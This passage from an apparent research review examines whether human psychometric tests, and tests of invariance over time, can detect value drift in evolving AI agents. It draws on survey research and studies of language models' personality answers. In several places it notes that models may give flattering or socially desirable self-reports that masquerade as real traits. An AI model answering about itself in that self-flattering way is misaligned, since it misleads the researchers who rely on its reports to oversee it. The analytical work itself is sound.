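The scalar test can also miss some violations of the definition. An item's residual combines pure error with something specific to the item, such as the reaction to the word "dear". If the agent's answer comes to depend twice as strongly on this specific part, the relation between the item and what underlies it has changed, which violates the definition. In the factor model, the change appears only as a larger residual variance, which scalar invariance permits. Meredith proved that scalar invariance can hold even when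 the definition is violated, and argued that strict invariance makes such a hidden change very unlikely but does not rule it out.

The most serious limitation is that the tests cannot show whether the factor represents "caring", a name the researcher chose. If the three items correlate only because the model tends to give flattering answers, and that tendency lasts for six months, the questionnaire can still pass at all four levels.

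Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about psychological tests for humans in general. They hold that the scores of people and models can be compared only if the test is invariant between them. But even if the item parameters looked similar, they argue, the construct might not transfer, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of beings with bodies and a social life. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may well return a number although the robot has no pulse. The monitor could also return the same number every day for six months, and so pass any test of invariance over time. Finding out whether the caring score measures caring would require evidence beyond the answers, such as whether checkpoints with higher scores put more work into helping the people they serve.

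## What repeated surveys of people show

In 1979 Howard and colleagues reported on a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards than before, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) retell the case in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* and give Howard's explanation that the participants now judged themselves by a different internal standard. Someone who has learned to notice dogmatism may well find more of it in their own behaviour.

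### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager had met the same difficulty in research on organisations, and in 1976 they distinguished three kinds of change. Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein quote the definitions in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (1984). In alpha change, the level of something changes while the respondent's scale and idea of the thing stay the same. In beta change, the respondent has also recalibrated some intervals of the scale. In gamma change, the respondent has redefined the thing being measured.

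For the agent whose caring answer went from 4 to 5, alpha change would mean value drift, beta change would mean that it used the scale differently, and gamma change would mean that it had a new idea of what caring for one's own people involves.

Alpha, beta and gamma change proved harder to tell apart than to define. Golembiewski's group factor-analysed the before and after answers and compared the two factor structures. Low agreement pointed to beta or gamma change, but in 1980 Golembiewski and Billingsley admitted that they could not specify what would count as beta change under this procedure.

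Schmitt and colleagues compared three later methods on 110 students who rated their instructor on 16 items early in a course and again around the first exam. The second time, 61 students answered in the class before the exam and 49 straight after it. In one method, students also rated an ideal course. Another was Howard's "then-test", in which respondents say on the second occasion how they felt at the start. The gap between the original rating and the remembered one indicates beta change, and the gap between the remembered rating and the new one indicates alpha change. The third method compared factor models of the two sets of answers, so it needed no extra questions.

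The then-test and the factor models led to fairly similar conclusions, but the method with ideal ratings led to rather different ones. The then-test also found more beta change on the student-interest scale among students who had not yet sat the exam, even though the exam was supposed to cause this change. In both groups, students remembered the first week as better than they had rated it at the time. They may have changed their standards or simply misremembered. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people infer their earlier state from their present one and a belief about how much they have changed. If so, a then-test would record that belief as a response shift.

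### Response shift and the factor model

In 1999, Sprangers and C. E. Schwartz (not Shalom Schwartz, of the value theory) brought these ideas together for health research. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation and named three sources: recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization.

Vanier and colleagues illustrate recalibration with a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The patient then has renal colic, which is far worse than anything they had imagined. Their back hurts as much as before, but they now rate it at 3. The same patient might also give more weight to being free of pain and less to playing sport when asked about quality of life, which would be reprioritization. If they began to count exhaustion as part of pain, that would be reconceptualization.

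In 2005, Oort mapped these sources onto the parameters of the factor model. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2015) gives the mapping as follows. The last column adds the level of invariance that fails in each case.

| Kind of response shift | What changes for the respondent | What changes in the model | Level that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
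| Reconceptualization | What the construct includes | Which items load on the factor | Configural |
| Reprioritization | How much each part of the construct counts | Sizes of the loadings | Metric |
| Uniform recalibration | The standard, by the same amount along the scale | Intercepts | Scalar |
| Nonuniform recalibration | The standard, unevenly along the scale | Residual variances | Strict |

The translation also makes it possible to split up a changed score. If the latent mean κ is zero on the first date, the change in an item's mean is

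$$(\nu_2 - \nu_1) + (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\,\kappa_2 + \lambda_1 \kappa_2.$$

The first term, from the change in the intercept, is recalibration. The second, from the change in the loading, is reprioritization or reconceptualization. The third, from the change in the value's importance, is what Oort calls true change. Suppose the intercept of a caring item rises by 0.2, its loading falls from 1 to 0.8, and the importance of caring rises from 0 to 0.5. The item's mean then rises by 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, of which 0.5 is true change.

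Verdam and colleagues applied this to 437 cancer patients in Amsterdam, who filled in the SF-36, a general health questionnaire, before starting chemotherapy or radiotherapy and again about four weeks later. On the five mental-health items, a model without any response shift fitted much worse than one with no equality constraints over time (chi-square 158.3 against 61.6). Freeing three parameters lowered the chi-square to 63.0. The item about being a very nervous person improved by 0.36 standard deviations of change. In the model, recalibration accounted for 0.30 of this and better mental health for only 0.04.

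"Recalibration" may be the wrong word for that 0.30. Patients waiting for chemotherapy have a particular reason to be nervous, and four weeks into treatment some of that reason has gone. They could be less nervous by the same standard as before, without a matching improvement in the other four items, and the model would show this as a changed intercept too. Vanier and colleagues make the general point that a violation of invariance may be necessary for a response shift but not sufficient. The labels for the other parameters are also partly a matter of convention. Schmitt's method treated changed loadings as a sign of beta change, a change in how people use the scale, whereas Oort treats them as reprioritization.

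The factor model could also easily miss the standard illustration of response shift, the back-pain patient. A new idea of the worst pain imaginable should lower the patient's ratings on every pain item. But as Verdam and colleagues explain, the model detects recalibration of an item only relative to the other items for the same factor. If all the items shift in proportion to their loadings, as in case C of the worked example, the model's estimate of pain falls instead.

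Vanier and colleagues, including Oort and Sprangers, have since narrowed the definition. They use "response shift" only for the effect, which occurs whenever change in the target construct does not fully explain the observed change. They treat recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization as possible causes. They also distinguish response shift from response bias, which operates regardless of an item's content, though either can break invariance. On their account, an agent that has stored the advice to stop hedging shows response bias, while an agent that has come to read "the people dear to him" as its colleagues shows response shift.

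Reprioritization is an awkward category for value questionnaires. In quality-of-life research, a change in a patient's values is a nuisance because it interferes with measuring health. Value questionnaires are meant to measure such changes, so it is less clear that a change in meaning is only an error in their case.

### Value questionnaires in panels and repeated surveys

People's answers to value questionnaires are fairly stable over several years. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave 270 people aged 20 to 28 the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures the ten original values, three times at four-year intervals. The correlation between people's scores, averaged over the ten values, was 0.69 across the first interval and 0.77 across the second. Random error lowers such correlations. If the scores had a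 reliability of 0.75 each time, for instance, a correlation of 0.69 would mean a correlation of about 0.92 between the underlying values.

Despite the high correlations, average importance scores rose for power, conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), and fell for achievement. These differences reflect changes in values only if the intercepts stayed the same, which the correlations cannot show.

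Somewhat better evidence comes from the pattern of individual changes. People whose scores on one value rose tended to show similar changes on neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle and different changes on opposite values. A general change in how people used the scale would not produce this pattern. A change in how they interpreted a few items might still explain part of it, especially if it affected neighbouring values together.

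Adolescents' values are less stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) reports the first longitudinal study of all 19 values in Schwartz's theory, measured with the PVQ-RR. It surveyed 465 high-school students, three quarters of them boys, four times over three years, from age 15 to 18. Correlations over the three years ranged from 0.30 for self-direction in action to 0.56 for conformity to rules. Relative to the other values, dominance and the protection of nature gained importance, while benevolence, stimulation, hedonism and face (one's public image) lost it. Here too, the changes followed the circular structure of values in Schwartz's theory.

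This study also compared each student's whole profile of values over time. The average correlation was 0.66 for the whole profile and 0.45 for its distinctive part, which leaves out what the students had in common. Most respondents put roughly the same values near the top, so even two strangers' profiles will correlate. A high correlation between an agent's profiles at release and in month six may therefore show little about whether that particular agent's values are stable.

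The largest body of data on invariance over time comes from the European Social Survey, which has used a 21-item version of the questionnaire about every two years since 2002. *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) compared the first two rounds and found metric and scalar invariance within each of 19 countries. Means seemed comparable across only a smaller set of countries, so invariance held more widely over two years than between countries.

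Invariance looks weaker over two decades of data. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers 11 rounds up to 2024, with 374,565 respondents in 261 national samples. Schwartz's model fitted the data as a whole, and countries were comparable in their covariances and patterns of means when all the years were pooled. But only 17 of the 35 countries that had taken part more than once showed even metric invariance over time. In the other 18, the loadings had changed, which also ruled out full scalar invariance. The model's fit worsened over the years, and the basic structure of the values changed.

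The two results are compatible. With two rounds, each loading has to match only once. In a country with all 11 rounds, it has to match in ten such comparisons, and words have more time to change their associations over twenty years. An agent measured every week would face many more comparisons. But the survey interviews different people in each round, so a loading may change because the population has changed, for example as older people die and younger ones enter the sample, even if no individual reads the items differently. A panel that follows the same people, or a series of checkpoints of one agent, doesn't have this problem.

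Relaxing the requirement helps for some values more than others. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance* used the Bayesian method with narrow priors on data from 274,447 people in the 15 countries that took part in all of the first six rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement were approximately comparable across countries in almost every round, but self-transcendence and conservation were comparable only across some of the countries. These comparisons are between countries, not dates, but self-transcendence includes benevolence, which includes the caring items.

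The Dutch LISS panel has surveyed the same people about their values every year since 2008, but it uses the older Rokeach Value Survey instead of Schwartz's questionnaire. Respondents rate single words or short phrases, such as "freedom" or "world peace", from 1 to 7. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) identified which of these items could stand in for Schwartz's values and built indexes for eight of the ten. They checked the structure by multidimensional scaling, which draws a map on which items with similar answers lie close together. The map is based on 6,768 respondents in the 2008 wave, so it cannot show whether the items kept their meaning afterwards.

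The meaning of a single-word item can easily shift. Smallenbroek and colleagues point out that "freedom" can mean many things without an explanation, and that one Dutch item, "geluk", can mean either luck or happiness. Four of the eight indexes also have only one or two items. A researcher can't test a factor model with a single item. With two items, Verdam and colleagues note, a researcher can tell that the intercepts have changed but not which item is responsible.

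Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, asked whether some respondents are more likely to change than others. They combined 13 longitudinal samples from seven cultures, covering 7,126 children and adolescents who reported their values between two and six times. They measured how well each child's first set of answers matched Schwartz's circle of values. A profile is incoherent if the child rates neighbouring values very differently or opposite values about the same. Children with less coherent profiles tended to change more later, whatever their age. The link was stronger when coherence was measured against the structure typical of the child's own sample than against Schwartz's theoretical structure.

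Daniel and colleagues propose that inconsistency among a person's goals drives them to change. Measurement error could produce a similar result. A child who answers partly at random will have an incoherent profile in the first survey, and their scores will move a lot by the second even if their values don't change. The same pattern would appear in children who didn't understand some of the items at first. An agent whose first profile is incoherent will probably show larger changes as well. It would be sensible to repeat the first measurement several times before interpreting these changes as drift, to see how much the scores move when nothing has happened in between.

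Psychologists often skip the test for invariance over time. Dang and Ma (2026), in *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough*, reviewed 186 articles from 12 psychology journals. All of them used the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which divides each score into a person's stable level and a deviation on the particular occasion. Researchers often use this model to study how individuals change, so it matters whether a score keeps its meaning over time. Of 597 variables for which evidence of longitudinal invariance was relevant, 214 (36 per cent) had any. Metric invariance held for 183, scalar for 98 and strict for 20, so about five variables in six had no reported evidence of full scalar invariance. The articles are not specifically about values, and some may have tested invariance without reporting it.

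### Does a comparison require invariance?

Researchers disagree about whether these gaps matter. The main dispute began with surveys of values across countries. In *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published in 2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue that the failure of invariance is an overstated problem and does not always show that people in different cultures understand the questions differently. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that several of their central arguments are mistaken, and gave two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions.

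One of Welzel's arguments is that answers on a scale with fixed ends cannot vary much when their mean is close to one end. On a scale from 1 to 6 with mean m, the variance can be at most (m − 1)(6 − m), which is 6 at a mean of 4 but only 0.96 at a mean of 5.8. Two items with a covariance of 1.2 in one country must therefore have a smaller covariance in another country where both means are 5.8, however people understand the words. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restate this point in reply to their critics in *Against the Mainstream*, and describe non-invariance as an artefact of differences between group means.

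This argument does not depend on the respondents being in different countries. If an agent comes to value caring much more and its answers to the most popular caring item pile up at 6, that item's covariances with the other two will fall, which looks just like the weakened loading in case D. A real change in values can therefore make a test of invariance fail. This may be a minor concern among young adults, whose values shift slowly, but an agent's answers could move much further in six months, and models that tend to give flattering answers may start close to the top of the scale.

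Meuleman and colleagues reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. Because these models include thresholds, a pile-up of answers at 6 need not weaken the estimated loading. This is a good answer as long as respondents still use enough of the options. If nearly every answer is a 6, the data contain little information about the lower thresholds, whichever model is used.

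A deeper disagreement is about what a value score is. In the factor model, how important caring is to a person causes their answers, so the answers should vary together. Psychologists call this a reflective measure. Welzel and colleagues treat value indexes as formative, which means that the items make up the construct, much as savings and property make up a household's wealth. Savings and property need not correlate, and more of one can compensate for less of the other, which Welzel and colleagues call compositional substitutability. If this model is right, weak or unstable correlations between items don't indicate a bad measure. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for seeing values this way.

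On the formative view, "caring" is simply the sum of three answers, so there is no underlying trait whose measurement a response habit could distort. An agent that learned to choose stronger words would be more caring by definition. The view therefore can't separate a change in an agent's values from a change in how it answers, which is a problem for anyone studying whether those values have drifted.

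Welzel also proposes judging a construct by whether it has strong and meaningful links to the variables it should be related to. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complains that researchers who insist on internal coherence throw out constructs that pass this test. One construct in dispute is his own index of emancipative values. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that Sokolov found the index lacks invariance across countries and cultural zones, except in its part on reproductive and sexual choice. Welzel and colleagues answer that this does not affect how well the index predicts other variables.

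Meuleman and colleagues respond that such links already presuppose comparable scores. The objection is even more serious for a claim about drift. Suppose that across forty agents the caring score correlates at 0.5 with the time each spends helping colleagues, both at release and in month six. If every caring score in month six were 0.4 higher, the correlation would still be 0.5, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. Such links can show that the score is related to caring on each date, but not that a rise in the average score is a rise in caring. It would help to check whether the time spent helping also rose, provided that the agents had as many opportunities to help on both dates.

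Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) deny more generally that invariance is a prerequisite for comparing groups. In their view, a failure means only that the difference between two groups is larger on some items than on others. Researchers can still report the average difference across a fixed set of items, just as medical researchers report a treatment's average effect when it helps some patients more than others. Robitzsch and Lüdtke also argue that dropping an item because it behaves differently may remove part of the construct, and that the usual repairs rest on untestable assumptions. Under partial invariance, which is one of these repairs, a comparison of Poland with Germany may also rely on different items from a comparison of Poland with Austria.

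Most of this applies to time as well. With partial invariance, the change from release to month one could be based on different items from the change from release to month six. In case B, where only the first caring item rose, 0.4 is the correct average change across the three answers. If that item rose because the agent now has colleagues to care about, discarding it might remove the most interesting result. But an average change in answers does not by itself show a change in values, and only comparing the items revealed that a single one was responsible.

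The effect of a violation depends on which parameter has changed. In the simulations in *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, one or two unequal intercepts substantially distorted the difference between two groups' average scores, while unequal loadings had only small effects. Likewise, in the worked example comparing two dates, the changed intercept in case B raised the scale average, but the changed loading in case D did not change it.

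Dang and Ma take a middle position for repeated measures. They treat scalar invariance as evidence that strengthens an interpretation, not as a requirement for every study. Without it, they say, a researcher may still interpret changes within a person, but needs some other justification and should be more cautious. This seems right for agents too. For a claim of value drift, that justification has to bear on the average level of the scores. Welzel's side offers stable correlations with other variables and a formative definition among its alternatives, but neither bears on that level.

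## Human psychological tests given to many language models

A test must have a meaning in an agent before it can keep that meaning over time. Most evidence on whether human tests work in language models comes from tests of personality and risk attitudes. The personality tests usually measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They mix forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool", where agreement lowers the score.

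Some researchers ask a model the questions directly and record its default answers, which might reveal something about the model itself. Others describe a person and ask the model to answer as that person. Those answers show how well the model imitates the differences between people, and a model could do that badly while having quite stable tendencies of its own.

### Early results from 2023

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tried both approaches on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. For the default answers they used 50 items that about a million people had also answered online. They measured "agree bias" by reversing the scores on the reverse-keyed items and subtracting the average of those scores from the average for the forward-keyed items. People score close to zero because they answer according to the content of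 the items. A program that always chose the strongest agreement would score 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models about 1.5. They often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89 per cent of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

For the simulated people, each language model answered a 60-item test as 100 different personas. In people's answers to this test, the items form five groups, one for each trait. No language model reproduced that pattern. GPT-4 came closest, but a five-factor model fitted to its answers had a CFI of only 0.58, where 0.95 is the usual minimum. (The same kind of model didn't fit people's answers to the 50-item test very well either, with a CFI of only 0.71.) Because the fit was so poor, Sühr and colleagues saw no point in testing whether loadings and intercepts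 were equal in people and language models.

The reliability figures did not reveal the problem. Llama 2's answers had an average reliability of 0.94 by Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate based on how strongly the items correlate, but a single factor per trait fitted them badly (CFI = 0.49). *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, which Dorner, Sühr and colleagues presented at a workshop the same year, also reports that models agreed with opposite items and that their answers lacked the five-factor structure.

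### Trait and response bias in 56 models

All three of those models are long out of date. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, June 2026) is a much larger study of default answers. It tested 56 models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary, on 29 instruments that large samples of people had already taken. Five instruments came from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The other 24 measured risk-taking, some by asking about it and others through tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Each model counted as one respondent. It saw every item in a fresh chat and gave its most probable answer rather than a randomly sampled one.

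The analysis rests on a simple model of an answer. For respondent i and item j,

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j\,(T_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, T is the respondent's trait, b is their response bias and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. It replaces the loading in the factor model used for invariance, while b shifts all of a respondent's intercepts by the same amount.

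Averaging over many items removes the noise and leaves

- mean of the forward-keyed items = T + b
- mean of the reverse-keyed items = 2m − T + b

A stronger trait raises the first mean and lowers the second, while a stronger bias raises both. Now take the covariance of the two means across respondents. The trait contributes its variance with a minus sign, because it enters the two means with opposite signs, and the bias contributes its variance with a plus sign. The cross terms vanish, because the model assumes that trait and bias are independent. So

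$$\text{Cov}(\text{forward}, \text{reverse}) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_T^2.$$

Each mean has a variance of σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>T</sub>². Dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation ρ between the two means, and a little rearranging gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_T^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

If respondents differ only in the trait, ρ is −1 and the share is 0. If they differ only in bias, ρ is +1 and the share is 1.

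Meyer and colleagues found the following correlations between the forward and reverse means.

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

Bias therefore accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Five of the models each answered all 300 items with the same number. Without them, the correlations for models still range from +.55 to +.74, so bias accounts for about 78 to 87 per cent of the differences.

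Among the open-weight models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, size made little difference to bias. The correlation between size and the absolute amount of bias was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly double that on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, but more weakly.

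These shares describe the differences between models in a group, not how much of any one model's answer is bias. A share of 81 to 90 per cent can arise because biases vary a lot or because the trait hardly varies. If every developer trained its models to the same level of agreeableness, the bias share would be 100 per cent, even though each model would have a definite level of the trait. Such uniform training is probably not the main explanation here, since the estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale on all five dimensions, which is an odd place for developers to aim. But because the share also depends on how much the trait varies, the figure can't be applied to an evolving agent's checkpoints, whose biases and traits may vary by different amounts.

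### A worked decomposition

Suppose four invented models answer an extraversion test on a scale from 1 to 5, with midpoint m = 3. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the forward and reverse means. The bias estimate is the average of the two means minus the midpoint. For model A, the trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3 and the bias estimate is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9.

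| Model | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias | Score from reverse-keyed items alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| B | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 3.6 |
| D | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | −0.3 | 3.2 |

Across the four models, the trait has a variance of 0.04 and the bias has a variance of 0.36. The covariance of the forward and reverse means is 0.32, which matches the formula, and each mean has a variance of 0.40. The correlation is 0.8 and the bias share is 90 per cent.

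Using only the forward-keyed items would make A and B the extraverts, while using only the reverse-keyed items, scored as usual as 6 minus the answer, would make it C and D. On the full test, A and C are equally extraverted, and slightly more so than B and D. Meyer and colleagues found the same instability in real models, including the leading proprietary ones, and found more of it on risk instruments than on personality instruments. They point out that a researcher could produce almost any profile by choosing the items.

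(The "agree bias" of 2023 is exactly twice this bias estimate. GPT-4's 0.6 corresponds to a bias of 0.3 points on each item, and the 1.5 of the other two models to 0.75.)

The same arithmetic applies to one agent tested on two dates. Suppose its forward mean rises from 3.6 to 4.0 over six months, and its reverse mean from 2.6 to 3.0. The trait estimate is 3.5 both times, but the bias rises from 0.1 to 0.5. With only forward-keyed items, the trait would have appeared to rise by 0.4.

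This partly solves case C in the earlier worked example, where a shared rise in the intercepts looked just like a rise in the latent variable. If the agent has become readier to agree with anything, a balanced test will reveal it. But if it has learned to give answers that flatter itself, it will agree more with "I am kind" and less with "I am cold", and the two means will move apart just as they would if it had become more agreeable. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts social desirability as trait. The PVQ-RR has no reverse-keyed items, so it doesn't allow even the check for general agreement, though centring removes a bias that is equal on all 57 items.

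### How bias produces high reliability

The share of reverse-keyed items in the 29 instruments ranged from none to half. After reverse-scoring, this share correlated with the average correlation between items at −.95 for the models and −.41 for people. The apparent consistency of the models' answers therefore depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items.

The four invented models show why. If each answer includes noise with a variance of 0.4, two forward-keyed items correlate at 0.5, because the trait and the bias each move both scores in the same direction. A forward-keyed item and a rescored reverse-keyed item correlate at −0.4, because the bias moves their scores in opposite directions. A test of ten forward-keyed items has an alpha of 0.91, which most psychologists would call excellent. With the same models, trait and bias, a test with five items of each kind has an alpha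 of zero, because the positive and negative correlations cancel exactly.

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one task. People's answers to balanced instruments remained consistent. The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompting methods that Meyer and colleagues tried, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain negations like "not" hardly changed the personality results, so difficulty with negations doesn't explain the pattern.

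Behavioural tasks had the same weakness. In a lottery task, labelling the risky choice A instead of B is equivalent to reverse-keying a questionnaire item. A model that simply prefers B will seem risk-seeking when the risky choice is labelled B and cautious when it is labelled A. Observing a model's choices is therefore not necessarily more reliable than asking it about itself.

The source of the bias is unclear. Some models in the sample leaned towards "yes" and others towards "no". Training by human feedback could make models too agreeable, but that would explain only the lean towards "yes". The leaning isn't noise, because it was fairly stable within each model, especially between similar instruments.

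That stability matters for repeated measurement, because a stable bias will look like a stable trait. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo took a Big Five test every two weeks for about four months. Its scores stayed much the same, even across a change of model version. This could reflect a lasting personality, but a lasting habit of answering would give the same result, and so would a memory of how such tests usually go in the training text. (Prompts that assigned the model a personality shifted the scores easily.)

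Meyer and colleagues list several limits to their results. They tested only finished assistants, not base models. The study covers only personality and risk, so its figures may not hold for values. Ten proprietary models are too few for much statistical inference, and their results date from April and May 2026. The response model also leaves out other response habits, such as favouring the middle or the ends of the scale.

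They suggest reversing the order of the answer labels on half of the items, an easy remedy that nobody had tested. Reversing the order on all items did not help.

### Do models differ in personality at all?

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five test to 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the content of five candidate tests suited language models. The original items, written for people, were unsuitable, but items adapted for language models could be suitable.

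Even with the best of these tests, Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at .92 or above, so most of the difference between models lay along a single dimension. This fits with the results on response bias, which concern what the differences consist of rather than how large they are.

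The study also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The trained versions scored higher on socially desirable traits. A general tendency to give flattering answers would explain this. It might also explain why four traits merged, since flattering answers about one trait tend to go with flattering answers about another. This tendency would also make the 10 to 19 per cent that Meyer's method attributes to traits harder to interpret, because that share includes social desirability.

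The comparison with base models is perhaps the most relevant part for evolving agents. It shows that further training can move a whole profile of scores in one direction, but not whether the training made the models more agreeable or only taught them to describe themselves that way. The same uncertainty could arise at every checkpoint of an agent whose weights change during use.

### Models that answer as other people

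Imitating people is harder for a model than answering for itself, because it must reproduce how people differ. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) tested how well 37 models could do this. It used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about their attitudes to change, engagement at work and performance. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, role and education, and filled in the questionnaire for each of them.

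The similarity score between the simulated and the real answers runs from 0 to 1 and combines measures such as the distribution of answers, the correlations between items and the differences between groups. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical generator with no language model, which copies the spread of answers and the correlations from 163 other employees, scored 0.82. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. For every model, a simple classifier could tell simulated from real respondents almost perfectly.

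The audit is most useful for its check on factor structure. Researchers often compare two sets of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the loadings are proportional. For the engagement questionnaire, the models' average congruence with people was 0.86, but it was still 0.76 after Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the item labels so that the items no longer matched. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. For the performance questionnaire, shuffling lowered the coefficient from 0.83 to 0.37, and all 30 models with a usable factor solution beat chance. Some structure did carry over, but the shuffled comparison was needed to identify which.

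The simulated employees were also too consistent. A person's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 across the items, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person's. By a standard criterion, a third of the pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as separate in the human data, compared with two thirds in the models' data. A model that treats a profile as "hard-working" may answer every item about work similarly, which raises the reliability figures but makes the measurement worse.

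Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also attempted a test of invariance but left it out of their scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably. They found that the form of the questionnaire affected the answers even when the model was simulating the same people. Using English instead of Lithuanian changed the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating the run did. Splitting the questionnaire into twelve short ones changed one model's average score on a subscale by more than a standard deviation.

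*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tests invariance directly. A digital twin here is a model that receives a real person's earlier survey answers and predicts their other answers. Zhang and Ma used two Big Five questionnaires and varied how much information the model received about each person. They then treated the items as a network in which related items are linked. Clusters of items replace factors, and an item's loading measures how strongly it contributes to its cluster.

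In the first study, one of four models reproduced the expected five clusters regardless of what information it was given about the people. The others mostly did so only after some items were removed, including, in one case, all the agreeableness items. No comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often larger in the twins. Results were somewhat better in the second study, where every comparison reached partial metric invariance and fewer than half of the items differed. But in that study even the people's answers did not form five clean clusters, so there was less structure to match.

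Better information about a person improved the predictions, especially if it was related to the trait in question, but it did not produce full metric invariance. Adjusting every item by a constant removed most of the difference in average trait scores but hardly improved the correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers on single items, as we would expect if the intercepts were not the only problem. A twin can predict a person's score quite well even though the items behind that score correlate differently among twins than among people.

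One of the datasets used to test the digital twins came from people who had answered several surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and the events of the period barely changed how well they predicted these people's answers, although the models usually recognised both when asked. Digital twins therefore seem a poor substitute for panel data on how people's answers change.

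None of this shows what a model's default answers measure. A model may be bad at imitating 100 different employees for reasons unrelated to its own tendencies, just as a person with a strong character may be a poor actor.

### Should researchers use human tests on AI?

In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving human psychological tests to language models. They call it an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait. Psychologists chose and scaled the items using data from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that doesn't include language models.

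They also point out that a human-looking average score proves little about a model. People's averages on the Big Five lie near the midpoint, between about 2.9 and 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that gives the same answer to every item, regardless of its content, will also score near the midpoint if the test has equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, because the two sets of scores cancel.

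Sühr and colleagues illustrate failed invariance between people and models with an item about being inventive, which should measure openness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on openness was .60, so openness explained 36 per cent of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so openness explained 6 per cent.

This example is weaker than it looks. People differ in openness, so an item that measures it well can have a high loading. If GPT-4 had a perfectly fixed level of openness, 100 runs would show no variation in the trait, and the loading would be near zero however well the item worked. The same would happen if one very open person took the test 100 times. The comparison is fair only if 100 runs of a model are like 100 people, and Sühr and colleagues admit that this is disputed.

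*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. Sühr and colleagues consider a test valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score.

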